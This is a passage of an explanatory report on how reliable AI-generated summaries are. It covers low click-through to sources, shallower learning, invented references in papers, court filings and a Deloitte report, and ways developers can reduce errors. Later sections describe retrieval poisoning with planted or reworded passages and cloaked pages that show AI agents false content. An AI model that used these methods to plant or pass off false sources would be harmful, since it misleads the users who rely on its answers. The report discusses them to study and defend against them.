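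*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same 1% figure, but it also describes a month of browsing by 900 US adults and seems to use the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Pew's figures don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Google shows summaries mostly for longer searches and for questions, some of which a single sentence can answer, such as how long a film is. The researchers will also have missed some clicks, because they repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries and recorded no more than three links from each. Still, even if the true figure were several times higher than 1%, people would have left nearly all the citations unopened.

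Chatbot users seldom open sources. PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search* reports that a team at Bocconi University in Milan found that 5.2% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of 56,578 households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% did not follow a single link in ten months. The comparison with Google is a little unfair, because some ChatGPT sessions, such as a request to rewrite an email, may have had no source to open.

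*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) discusses a British survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Similarly, a quarter of households in the Bocconi data did so at least once. The Ipsos figure comes from research for a publishers' trade body, whose members lose money when people don't click, but the browsing records suggest that it is not too low.

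There is some evidence on the other side. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people searched for academic literature with and without AI summaries. They opened an average of 3.8 results with the summaries and 4.7 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily have missed a real effect. In *Beyond Search* (2026), Gholami, Firullo and colleagues found that people who had adopted language models visited a broader range of websites and often combined the models with ordinary search. That could be true even if few chatbot answers lead to a click, because a chatbot may give someone an idea that they look up elsewhere. But people who take up a new tool may already be growing more curious about a subject, so the tool may not be why they visit more kinds of websites.

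### What do people learn from a summary?

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania ran the largest set of experiments on this question. They randomly assigned people to research a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, with either a language model or a traditional search engine, according to Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People who used the language model reported gaining shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun argue that this can happen even when both groups see the same core facts, because people who search the web have to find and combine the sources themselves.

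Self-reports are weak evidence here because the effort of struggling through ten web pages may itself make a person feel knowledgeable. The researchers also asked participants to write advice based on what they had learned, and showed it to people who did not know how the writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that 1,501 such readers found the advice from language-model users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

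That result is more convincing, but it measures the quality of writing, which also depends on effort. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants received the same payment regardless of the quality of their advice. People who read a quick summary may also have put less effort into the writing task. Someone researching their own garden might be more thorough, whichever tool they used. Melumad, in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old fashioned web search*, says only that people "tend to" develop shallower knowledge, which fits the evidence better than headlines that call AI bad for learning.

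Two other widely quoted studies are more about writing and office work than reading. In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Nataliya Kosmyna, asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. An EEG, which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

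People understandably struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret, because weaker connections may only mean that the task took less effort, as arithmetic does with a calculator. The groups were also small, and only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they switched between using ChatGPT and working without it. The data don't support the popular conclusion that ChatGPT causes lasting mental decline.

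Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey can't show that AI weakened anybody's judgement, because it relied on workers' descriptions of their own habits and didn't test their reasoning. The workers may also have trusted the AI mainly with tasks that needed little thought.

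### When does it make sense to delegate?

The experiments with wrong answers also contain evidence in favour of using AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by 25 points, while one that was wrong lowered it by 14. Suppose that a chatbot is right with probability a, and that people use it as they did in that experiment. Access to it then improves average accuracy if

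0.710a + 0.315(1 − a) > 0.458

which is true when a is greater than about 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong in six cases out of ten would still have helped slightly. The threshold is low because the puzzles were hard and many people got them wrong unaided. In the third experiment, people with money and feedback did better on their own, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.53.

AI can also help people who have little time to think. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved 33% of puzzles without the chatbot. Those of them who used it at least twice solved 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. The gain is too large to dismiss, although these users chose to consult the chatbot and so may differ from the rest.

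AI does not always make people learn less. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard found that physics students learned more with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. They had designed the tutor to guide students through problems step by step, so the result is little evidence about the effects of reading a finished summary. But it suggests that the harm depends on how much of the work the AI leaves to the learner.

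Following AI advice is usually rational, as Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, and Shaw and Nave write that even cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nobody can check everything they read. In simple terms, a check is worth making if

p · d · L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d the probability that the check would reveal the error, L the cost of acting on the error and c the cost of checking. Suppose that one answer in five contains a serious inaccuracy, as in the EBU and BBC study of news, and that a five-minute check would catch 80% of such errors. The check is then worthwhile if an error would cost more than 5/(0.2 × 0.8), or about 31 minutes. Few people would lose that much by being wrong about a celebrity's age, but many would by being wrong about a tax deadline.

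This reasoning also covers people who would never have read the source. Without summaries, someone with 40 unread reports may know nothing about most of them. Melumad and Yun's experiments compared summaries with web searches, not with reading nothing, so they don't show that summaries leave such a person worse off.

However, the argument assumes that users know roughly how likely an error is, and the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not adjust their behaviour to that likelihood unless somebody told them the right answers. An error may also harm people other than the user. A manager who forwards an unchecked summary saves her own time but leaves her colleagues with the error, and lawyers who file invented cases harm courts and clients.

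Opening the cited page rarely exposes a planted claim, so d is very small for that check. Consulting an independent source is still worthwhile if L is large.

### How the two harms combine

People who read only a summary may learn less about the subject, which may make it harder for them to notice errors in the next summary. When they miss an error, they keep trusting the summaries and have no reason to go back to the sources. If this is right, overreliance could reinforce itself. Separate experiments support parts of this argument to different degrees.

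| Step | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People read the summary instead of the source | Browsing records from Pew Research Center and the Bocconi team | Doesn't establish that the summary is the cause |
| They learn less about the subject | Experiments by Melumad and Yun | Relies on self-reports and ratings of advice |
| Because they know less, they miss more errors | Confident students resisted false answers better, according to Jones and colleagues | Nobody varied how much the students knew |
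| Because they miss errors, they go on trusting the AI | Without feedback, a record of wrong answers made no difference, according to Jones and colleagues | Five conversations in one sitting |

The third step is crucial because it connects shallow learning to overreliance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who were more confident in their answers were harder to persuade. There is some evidence that this was partly due to knowledge, not just stubbornness. In the first conversation, always about a question the student felt sure of, the chatbot persuaded 84% of students when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. On questions where students felt unsure, it persuaded them equally well of true and false answers. So some prior knowledge seems to help people tell good arguments from bad ones, though more than half of the confident students still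 gave up a correct answer.

Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, did better when the chatbot was wrong. These traits are related to knowledge of a subject but distinct from it. Reading a summary instead of a report may leave someone less informed about the subject, but there is no reason to think it makes them worse at reasoning in general.

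Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain on the same people. A study could randomly assign participants to read a report, an accurate summary of it or nothing, and then give them all a second summary that contained errors. If those who had read the full report caught more of the errors than those who had read the accurate summary, that would support the third step directly. Comparing the summary readers with those who had read nothing would show whether reading a summary helps people spot errors at all. To find out whether the effect builds up, researchers would have to repeat this for months, using topics the participants cared about and assistants that made errors as rarely as real ones do.

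## What damage do invented sources do in courts, official reports and science?

Invented sources are easier to count than most other errors in AI answers, which somebody has to judge statement by statement. A paper or court decision either exists or doesn't, so researchers can check millions of references against databases, and lawyers can look up every case an opponent cites. They have found invented sources in scientific papers, court filings and government reports.

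### How a model composes a reference

References follow a strict pattern of names, year, title, journal and often an identifier that leads to the paper online. Without web search, a model writes a reference like any other text, with each part narrowing down the next. A question about earthquake-proofing old buildings suggests the names of engineers in that field, the names suggest a title, and the title suggests a journal. If the model has learned the real reference well, this process reproduces it. Otherwise, the parts still fit together, but nothing in the process checks whether the paper exists.

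The errors show that models assemble references piece by piece. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the authors only 51.7%. When the author list was wrong, typically the first name was correct and the rest were invented. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

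Familiar names make a fake reference harder to spot, because a reader who recognises a name has less reason to look up the title. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched some of the names in apparently invented references to real scientists. Those scientists had 68.8% more publications than the ones credited in comparable real references.

### How often do models invent references?

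Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software compared each citation's title, authors and year with three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100. In the main results, Naser counts any citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated. The table also shows the rates with a threshold of 65.

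| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

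The second column is probably more accurate. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it classified 71 as real. With the lower threshold, the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. Both columns cover small and mid-sized models without web search.

Naser also reports that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that told them not to cite papers, and concludes that asking for citations causes the fabrication. The result shows only that models can follow an instruction not to cite, because the prompts didn't test what they do when a user asks a question without mentioning citations.

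The most useful finding was that titles given by several models were more likely to be real. Only 16.5% of titles that one model gave matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. This is probably because a real paper is mentioned in the training data of many models, whereas two models are unlikely to invent the same title. When a single model made three attempts, 28.6% of the titles it gave only once were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

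Naser calls the rise from 16.5% to 95.6% a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, but this is misleading because the 16.5% covers only titles that no other model gave. Across all the answers, 58% of citations passed the stricter test. Some prompts also asked the models to choose from a supplied list of papers. If the agreement analysis included those answers, models would have agreed on real papers just by picking from the same list. Agreement favours famous work, so a researcher who relied on it would discard real papers that few models have learned. Agreement also suggests only that a paper exists, not that it supports the claim.

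Newer models invent fewer references, but still many. Across the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. The models had no web search. Also, 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so a suitable paper may not have existed for some of those 50.

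### How many reach published papers?

A team at Columbia University led by Maxim Topaz audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. Software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the paper's citation. It filtered out harmless mismatches, then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

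The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of affected papers rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The more widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 56.9.

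The same team then checked 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing in a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that an automated tool examined 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated. The share of papers with flagged references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23.0 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated. If false alarms were about as frequent in 2023 as in 2026, they made up a larger part of the earlier figure, and the real increase was steeper than the reported one.

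Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fake. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and measured the share that matched nothing. Some real references always fail to match, for example because of a garbled title or an obscure journal. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models:

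estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the papers added to the four collections in 2025 contained 146,932 invented references.

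### Why do the estimates differ?

The *Lancet* audit and the study by Zhao and colleagues both covered PubMed Central, so one can compare them directly. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so the share of references was

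51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues, 0.27%, is about 20 times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team could check. The *Lancet* audit covered 97.1 million of 126 million references and left out those without a usable identifier. The *PNAS* study covered only references with a DOI, the standard identifier for papers. An invented reference may well lack a working identifier, so both audits probably skipped many of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by searching by title. But the excess they found would include anything else that became more common after 2022, such as citations of real sources that databases don't cover. They call their estimate a likely lower bound, but it's safer to say that the audits' figures are too low and the true figure for PubMed Central is uncertain.

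The rate also depends on whether researchers count invented references or the papers containing them. A paper with 18 invented references adds 18 to the first count and one to the second. In the *PNAS* study, 27 papers with at least five fabricated references each together accounted for more than a third of all fabricated references, although most affected papers had only one or two.

### Was AI the cause?

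林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, quotes Topaz as saying in an interview that the *Lancet* audit establishes that the problem exists but not what causes it. Paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts, may also have contributed, but they can use chatbots too, so the two explanations overlap. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* similarly notes that the *PNAS* study's results could include authors' mistakes and deliberate manipulation.

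The timing only roughly fits AI as the cause. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the Columbia team argues that ChatGPT took off in late 2022 and papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, so AI-written text would have become common in the archive around mid-2024, when the rate began to climb. But 200 days from late 2022 is only mid-2023. Zhao and colleagues also found the steepest rise from mid-2024, and they suggest that it reflects later tools that search for sources and insert citations automatically. The two Columbia studies start in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so only Zhao and colleagues can show that the rate was flat before then.

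They also have better evidence than timing. They estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how heavily authors had used AI. Invented references were more common in subfields with more AI use (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing. Careless authors may be more likely to use AI, but carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain the pattern, because careless authors before 2022 did not produce this many references to nonexistent sources.

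Some authors have admitted that AI produced their false references. *谁的锅？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The authors had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to turn into formatted references, and they didn't check the results. Most of the article's dozen or so references did not exist. The authors had apparently started with identifiers for real papers, which ordinary reference software could have looked up. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, an AI tool that Topaz himself was using to polish a paper inserted a fake reference, which peer reviewers missed before an editor caught it.

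### What happens to the affected papers?

Publishers usually do nothing about papers that cite invented sources. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. In the *PNAS* study, journals had retracted two of 619 papers.

Checks before publication don't remove many of the fakes either. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the suspected fakes remained in the published versions. An earlier Columbia study found that fabricated references were about twice as common in medRxiv preprints as in peer-reviewed articles. The bioRxiv figure is better evidence of how many fakes reviewers catch, because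 it followed the same papers through publication, while the Columbia study compared different papers by different authors.

The harm an invented source does to a paper depends on what it was cited for. If it supports a remark in the introduction, it is embarrassing, but the experiment may still be sound. If it supplies the evidence for the conclusion, the conclusion may have no support. In one surgical paper, 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two incidental references are fake. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one critic, Mohammad Hosseini, says the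 team did not separate incidental references from those that mattered to a paper's conclusions.

The main worry is review articles, which had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers. Doctors' guidelines draw on reviews, and Columbia Nursing says other papers and systematic reviews already cite some of the invented references. Topaz warned on CBS that doctors could be choosing treatments based on studies that never existed, though his team hasn't traced an invented reference to a particular treatment decision. The team is now asking experts to grade how much several hundred of these references matter to the papers that cite them.

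Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, also thinks the count misses the bigger problem of AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. This seems right, because an automated check can find a title that doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

### Courts

Legal arguments in the United States rely heavily on earlier decisions, so an invented case can make a weak claim look settled. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, then repeatedly asked it for supporting decisions. ChatGPT supplied invented cases with names, courts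 and quotations, and the firm cited several in a brief filed in March 2023.

Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they couldn't find the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had replied that it was. The firm submitted supposed extracts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions. His opinion makes clear that the lawyers would have been in much less trouble if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. Castel dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

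The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It lists hundreds from the United States, and the number keeps growing. The errors include invented decisions, false quotations from real ones and real decisions that don't support the filing's claims. Some were filed by lawyers and others by people representing themselves. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing.

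The database includes only cases in which a court dealt with invented material, so it can't show what share of all filings contain it. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents who have learned to look for it. Courts have an advantage over journals in catching fake sources because the other side has a strong reason to check each citation, whereas a journal's reviewers gain nothing by looking up 40 references. Avianca's lawyers found the fake cases within two weeks by making such checks.

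### A government report with invented sources

Official reports have no opposing party to check their sources. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed a book he had never heard of to one of his colleagues, and the book did not exist. He found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

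In a corrected version that October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

That was meant to be reassuring, but Rudge noticed that in places the new version replaced one invented source with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source, and that somebody had looked for support afterwards. If he is right, correcting the references improved the report's appearance more than its evidence. The discovery also depended on luck, because a reader who did not know the supposed author's work would have had little reason to doubt that the book existed.

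### Do invented references feed back into later AI answers?

Once an invented reference is published, other authors can copy it, databases can index it, and a later model can learn it or find it in a search. The later model would then be repeating a published error rather than inventing one, and a user who opened the published page would find the reference there.

Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar already lists a growing number of references that other papers cite but that lead to no real publication. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports on a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to people who apparently don't exist.

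There is much less evidence that models then repeat these references. Topaz and colleagues tested this by giving models the 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print. If the models had learned the fabricated references, they might have repeated them, but they almost never did. When they fabricated a reference, they generally made up a new one. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases.

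This fits the experiments on training-data poisoning, in which a model typically needed thousands of documents to absorb a false fact. Most invented references appear in one paper or a handful. Some of the papers may also be too recent for the models to have learned from them. Zhao and colleagues still warn that future models will learn today's hallucinations, and cite research on models that get worse when trained on other models' output. That research is about a general loss of quality, not whether a model will cite a particular fake paper.

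The loop could work more easily through search, which the 26-model test did not include. An assistant that looks up a doubtful title and finds it in a database may conclude that the paper exists. The software Zhao and colleagues used has the same weakness. It accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing a work with that title, so it would accept an invented paper if enough authors had copied the reference.

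## What can developers do to reduce invention and resist planted sources?

Most of developers' remedies for false answers treat agreement as evidence, as does software that accepts a reference because several papers cite it. These remedies compare several answers from one model, a claim with its citation, or one web page with another. Checking for agreement works well against random mistakes, which seldom match, but poorly if the model makes the same mistake every time or one person wrote all the pages.

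### Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Developers can discourage guessing during training by giving a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, where r is between 0 and 1. If the model has probability p of being right, it earns an average of p points by answering and r by abstaining, so it should answer only if p is greater than r. Setting r to 0.75 gives the same threshold as the three-point penalty for errors in the open-rubric experiment. Vempala calls the goal behavioural calibration, which means the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a target that can change with the context.

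One value of r won't suit every question, so *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, sets the reward for declining separately for each one. It bases the reward on how often a version of the agent that never abstains gets the question right. It raises very low rates to a small minimum, such as 5%, so that the agent doesn't give up on hard questions too early. It also adjusts the reward to counter what the paper calls "lazy refusal", where an agent drifts towards refusing because a refusal takes much less work than a search with several steps.

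*TIAR* (2026) reports that an earlier study cut hallucination by 19.1% using three-way rewards of this kind. That figure is second-hand, and it could mean percentage points or a relative fall. OpenAI's tests of gpt-5-thinking are more informative about the limits, because training the model to admit that a tool had failed did little to improve how it handled other unanswerable questions.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure can also make it withhold correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) says that models trained with existing methods still refuse too often and become less accurate and useful, though this criticism supports the paper's case for its own method.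 In MASH, one of the methods it describes, developers train the model to search when it is unsure, then treat each attempt to search as an "I don't know".

### Asking the same question several times

A developer can also look for signs of doubt in a finished model. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which researchers developed in 2023 and 2024. The software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other, which a second, smaller model decides. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as

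H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Dividing H by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of answers, gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the software asks a model ten times why TechCorp missed its forecast, without giving it the article. Five answers blame the supply chain in various words, three blame weak demand and two blame exchange rates. Then

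H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

and the score is 1.03/2.30, or about 0.45. Ten different causes would score 1. Ten versions of the same cause would score 0, however much the wording varied. A developer might have the assistant abstain above 0.3, in which case the user would get no answer here, although the most common one was right. The score measures doubt and can't pick out the true answer.

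Semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, so a low score is weaker evidence of factual grounding than *HalluScan* takes it to be. If the model has firmly learned that demand was weak, all ten answers will say so and the score will be 0, even if that is false. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as catching only hallucinations in which the model makes up something different each time. In the February 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, the simpler two-answer check also missed errors that the model repeated.

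*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method also takes a lot of computation, because it always requires several answers. Long reports need a version that works claim by claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* generates 25 answers to each prompt and checks whether each one supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. Newer detectors are designed to avoid this repetition by using probes, which are simple classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of error while it writes. A 2025 version works on long texts. Detectors are difficult to compare, since even semantic entropy comes in several forms. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, whereas *HalluScan* counts answers equally.

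### Looking things up and checking the citations

Retrieval can supply facts that the model lacks. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama 2 model 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about recent news. The model got 2% right from memory and 61% right with ten passages from Google Search. When the researchers planted one false passage among the ten, accuracy fell to 9%. Today's models are much better, so these percentages are out of date, but the test shows that retrieval, the best remedy for invention, can also let in planted pages.

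An automatic citation check addresses cases where the model reads a good page but misreports it. A developer can have a model compare each claim with the passage cited for it, much as Zhan and colleagues did, and remove or rewrite any claim that fails before the user sees the report. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which citations fully supported only about half the sentences from AI search engines, and a 2026 tool that detects and corrects false references in reports from commercial research agents. The check requires at least one extra model call for most claims.

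A claim taken from a planted page will pass such a check. Luo and colleagues also describe how a website can mislead a reader who opens the link afterwards. The site can detect the software that fetches pages for an agent and send it a false version, while showing people a harmless one. Fraudsters have long done this to search engines, but none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had examined it for research agents.

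### Screening documents and ranking sources

Developers can try to keep false documents out before a model learns from them. Filters for junk and poor writing help little, as the Dolma 3 tests showed, but provenance records are more useful. If a dataset's publisher stores a cryptographic hash of each page (a short code that changes whenever the text does), a developer can discard pages that have changed since then. This also discards honest corrections, and it doesn't catch pages that were false from the start. A record of where each document came from lets the developer remove a whole site once someone discovers that it carries false documents, though a model that has already learned from the site needs further training. In medicine, a developer can also check the finished model's claims against a knowledge graph.

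Developers can set stricter rules for small document collections. *RAGShield* (2026), a design for government systems, accepts only documents with a valid cryptographic signature. This stops outsiders from planting documents, but it doesn't stop an employee with a valid signature from changing the amount of a benefit. The system therefore also compares the same figure across several sources, which works as long as fewer than half of them are compromised. Developers can't apply the same rules to the open web, because few pages are signed and anyone can publish.

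Search tools can instead rank pages by reliability, but it is not obvious what to measure. *SourceBench* (2026) scores pages cited in AI answers on eight qualities. It finds that well-regarded sites also tend to disclose who owns them, but that freshness has almost no correlation with any of the other qualities. Ranking pages by authority therefore offers little protection against the old articles that led assistants to present outdated news as current.

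Reliability also depends on the question. A supplement company's website is a good source for the company's address but not for whether its pills work. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore rates each page against a particular question. The ratings cover the publisher's stake in the answer, how strongly the page argues for one side, how much it conceals about the publisher's interests and how independent it appears. The paper warns that a low risk score does not guarantee that a page is safe. Nobody knows whether its two reviewers would have agreed on the ratings, because they divided 200 pages between them and never rated the same one.

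Luo and colleagues find that ranking uses the publisher's identity as a proxy for whether the text is true, so a comment on a popular page is treated as more credible because of who publishes the page. The Cornell Tech researchers argue that blocking every page that accepts comments may exclude useful first-hand experience.

### Do several pages mean several sources?

Newspapers often reprint the same agency story, so ten articles may contain the work of one reporter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then tested whether language models count copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, in reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

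| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no other evidence, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, but only after it was told that the reports had one source. When the copies differed in wording, it still accepted 36% of the claims despite a note that the copies were rewrites of one story.

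Software can look for copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues linked any two articles that shared enough five-word sequences. This caught 92% of the reprints they had edited as a newspaper might, by cutting the ending and the agency credit, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. The team therefore added a second test, which measures the share of names in a later report that are missing from an earlier one. Independent reporters usually mention new people and places, which rewrites seldom do. The test separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but caught only 17% of real articles that journalists had derived from a shared source.

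Even so, removing the copies helped. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this filter, Phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of the false claims. With it, Phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by plain copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for Phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. It would still let through a false story that publishers agree on without copying one another.

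Filters that catch more reworded passages also flag more honest ones. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, planted groups of six passages that supported the same false answer. A filter that looked for shared words caught every group of near-identical passages but none of the reworded groups. A filter based on similarity of meaning caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of pairs of honest passages on the same topic. When set to accept looser matches, it caught 98.6% and wrongly flagged 12.1%. Rewording also made the attack more persuasive. Qwen2.5-72B gave the planted answer to 4.0% of questions after reading identical passages and to 22.8% after reading reworded ones.

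A language model can also judge directly whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a model group the cited pages by "evidence root", meaning the original interview, measurement or dataset, and requires at least two roots. Separate interviews with TechCorp's chief executive by two reporters would count as two roots, while two articles repeating the same company statement would count as one. Phrases such as "according to AP" help with the grouping, but someone who plants pages has an incentive to leave them out.

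### Answering from each passage alone

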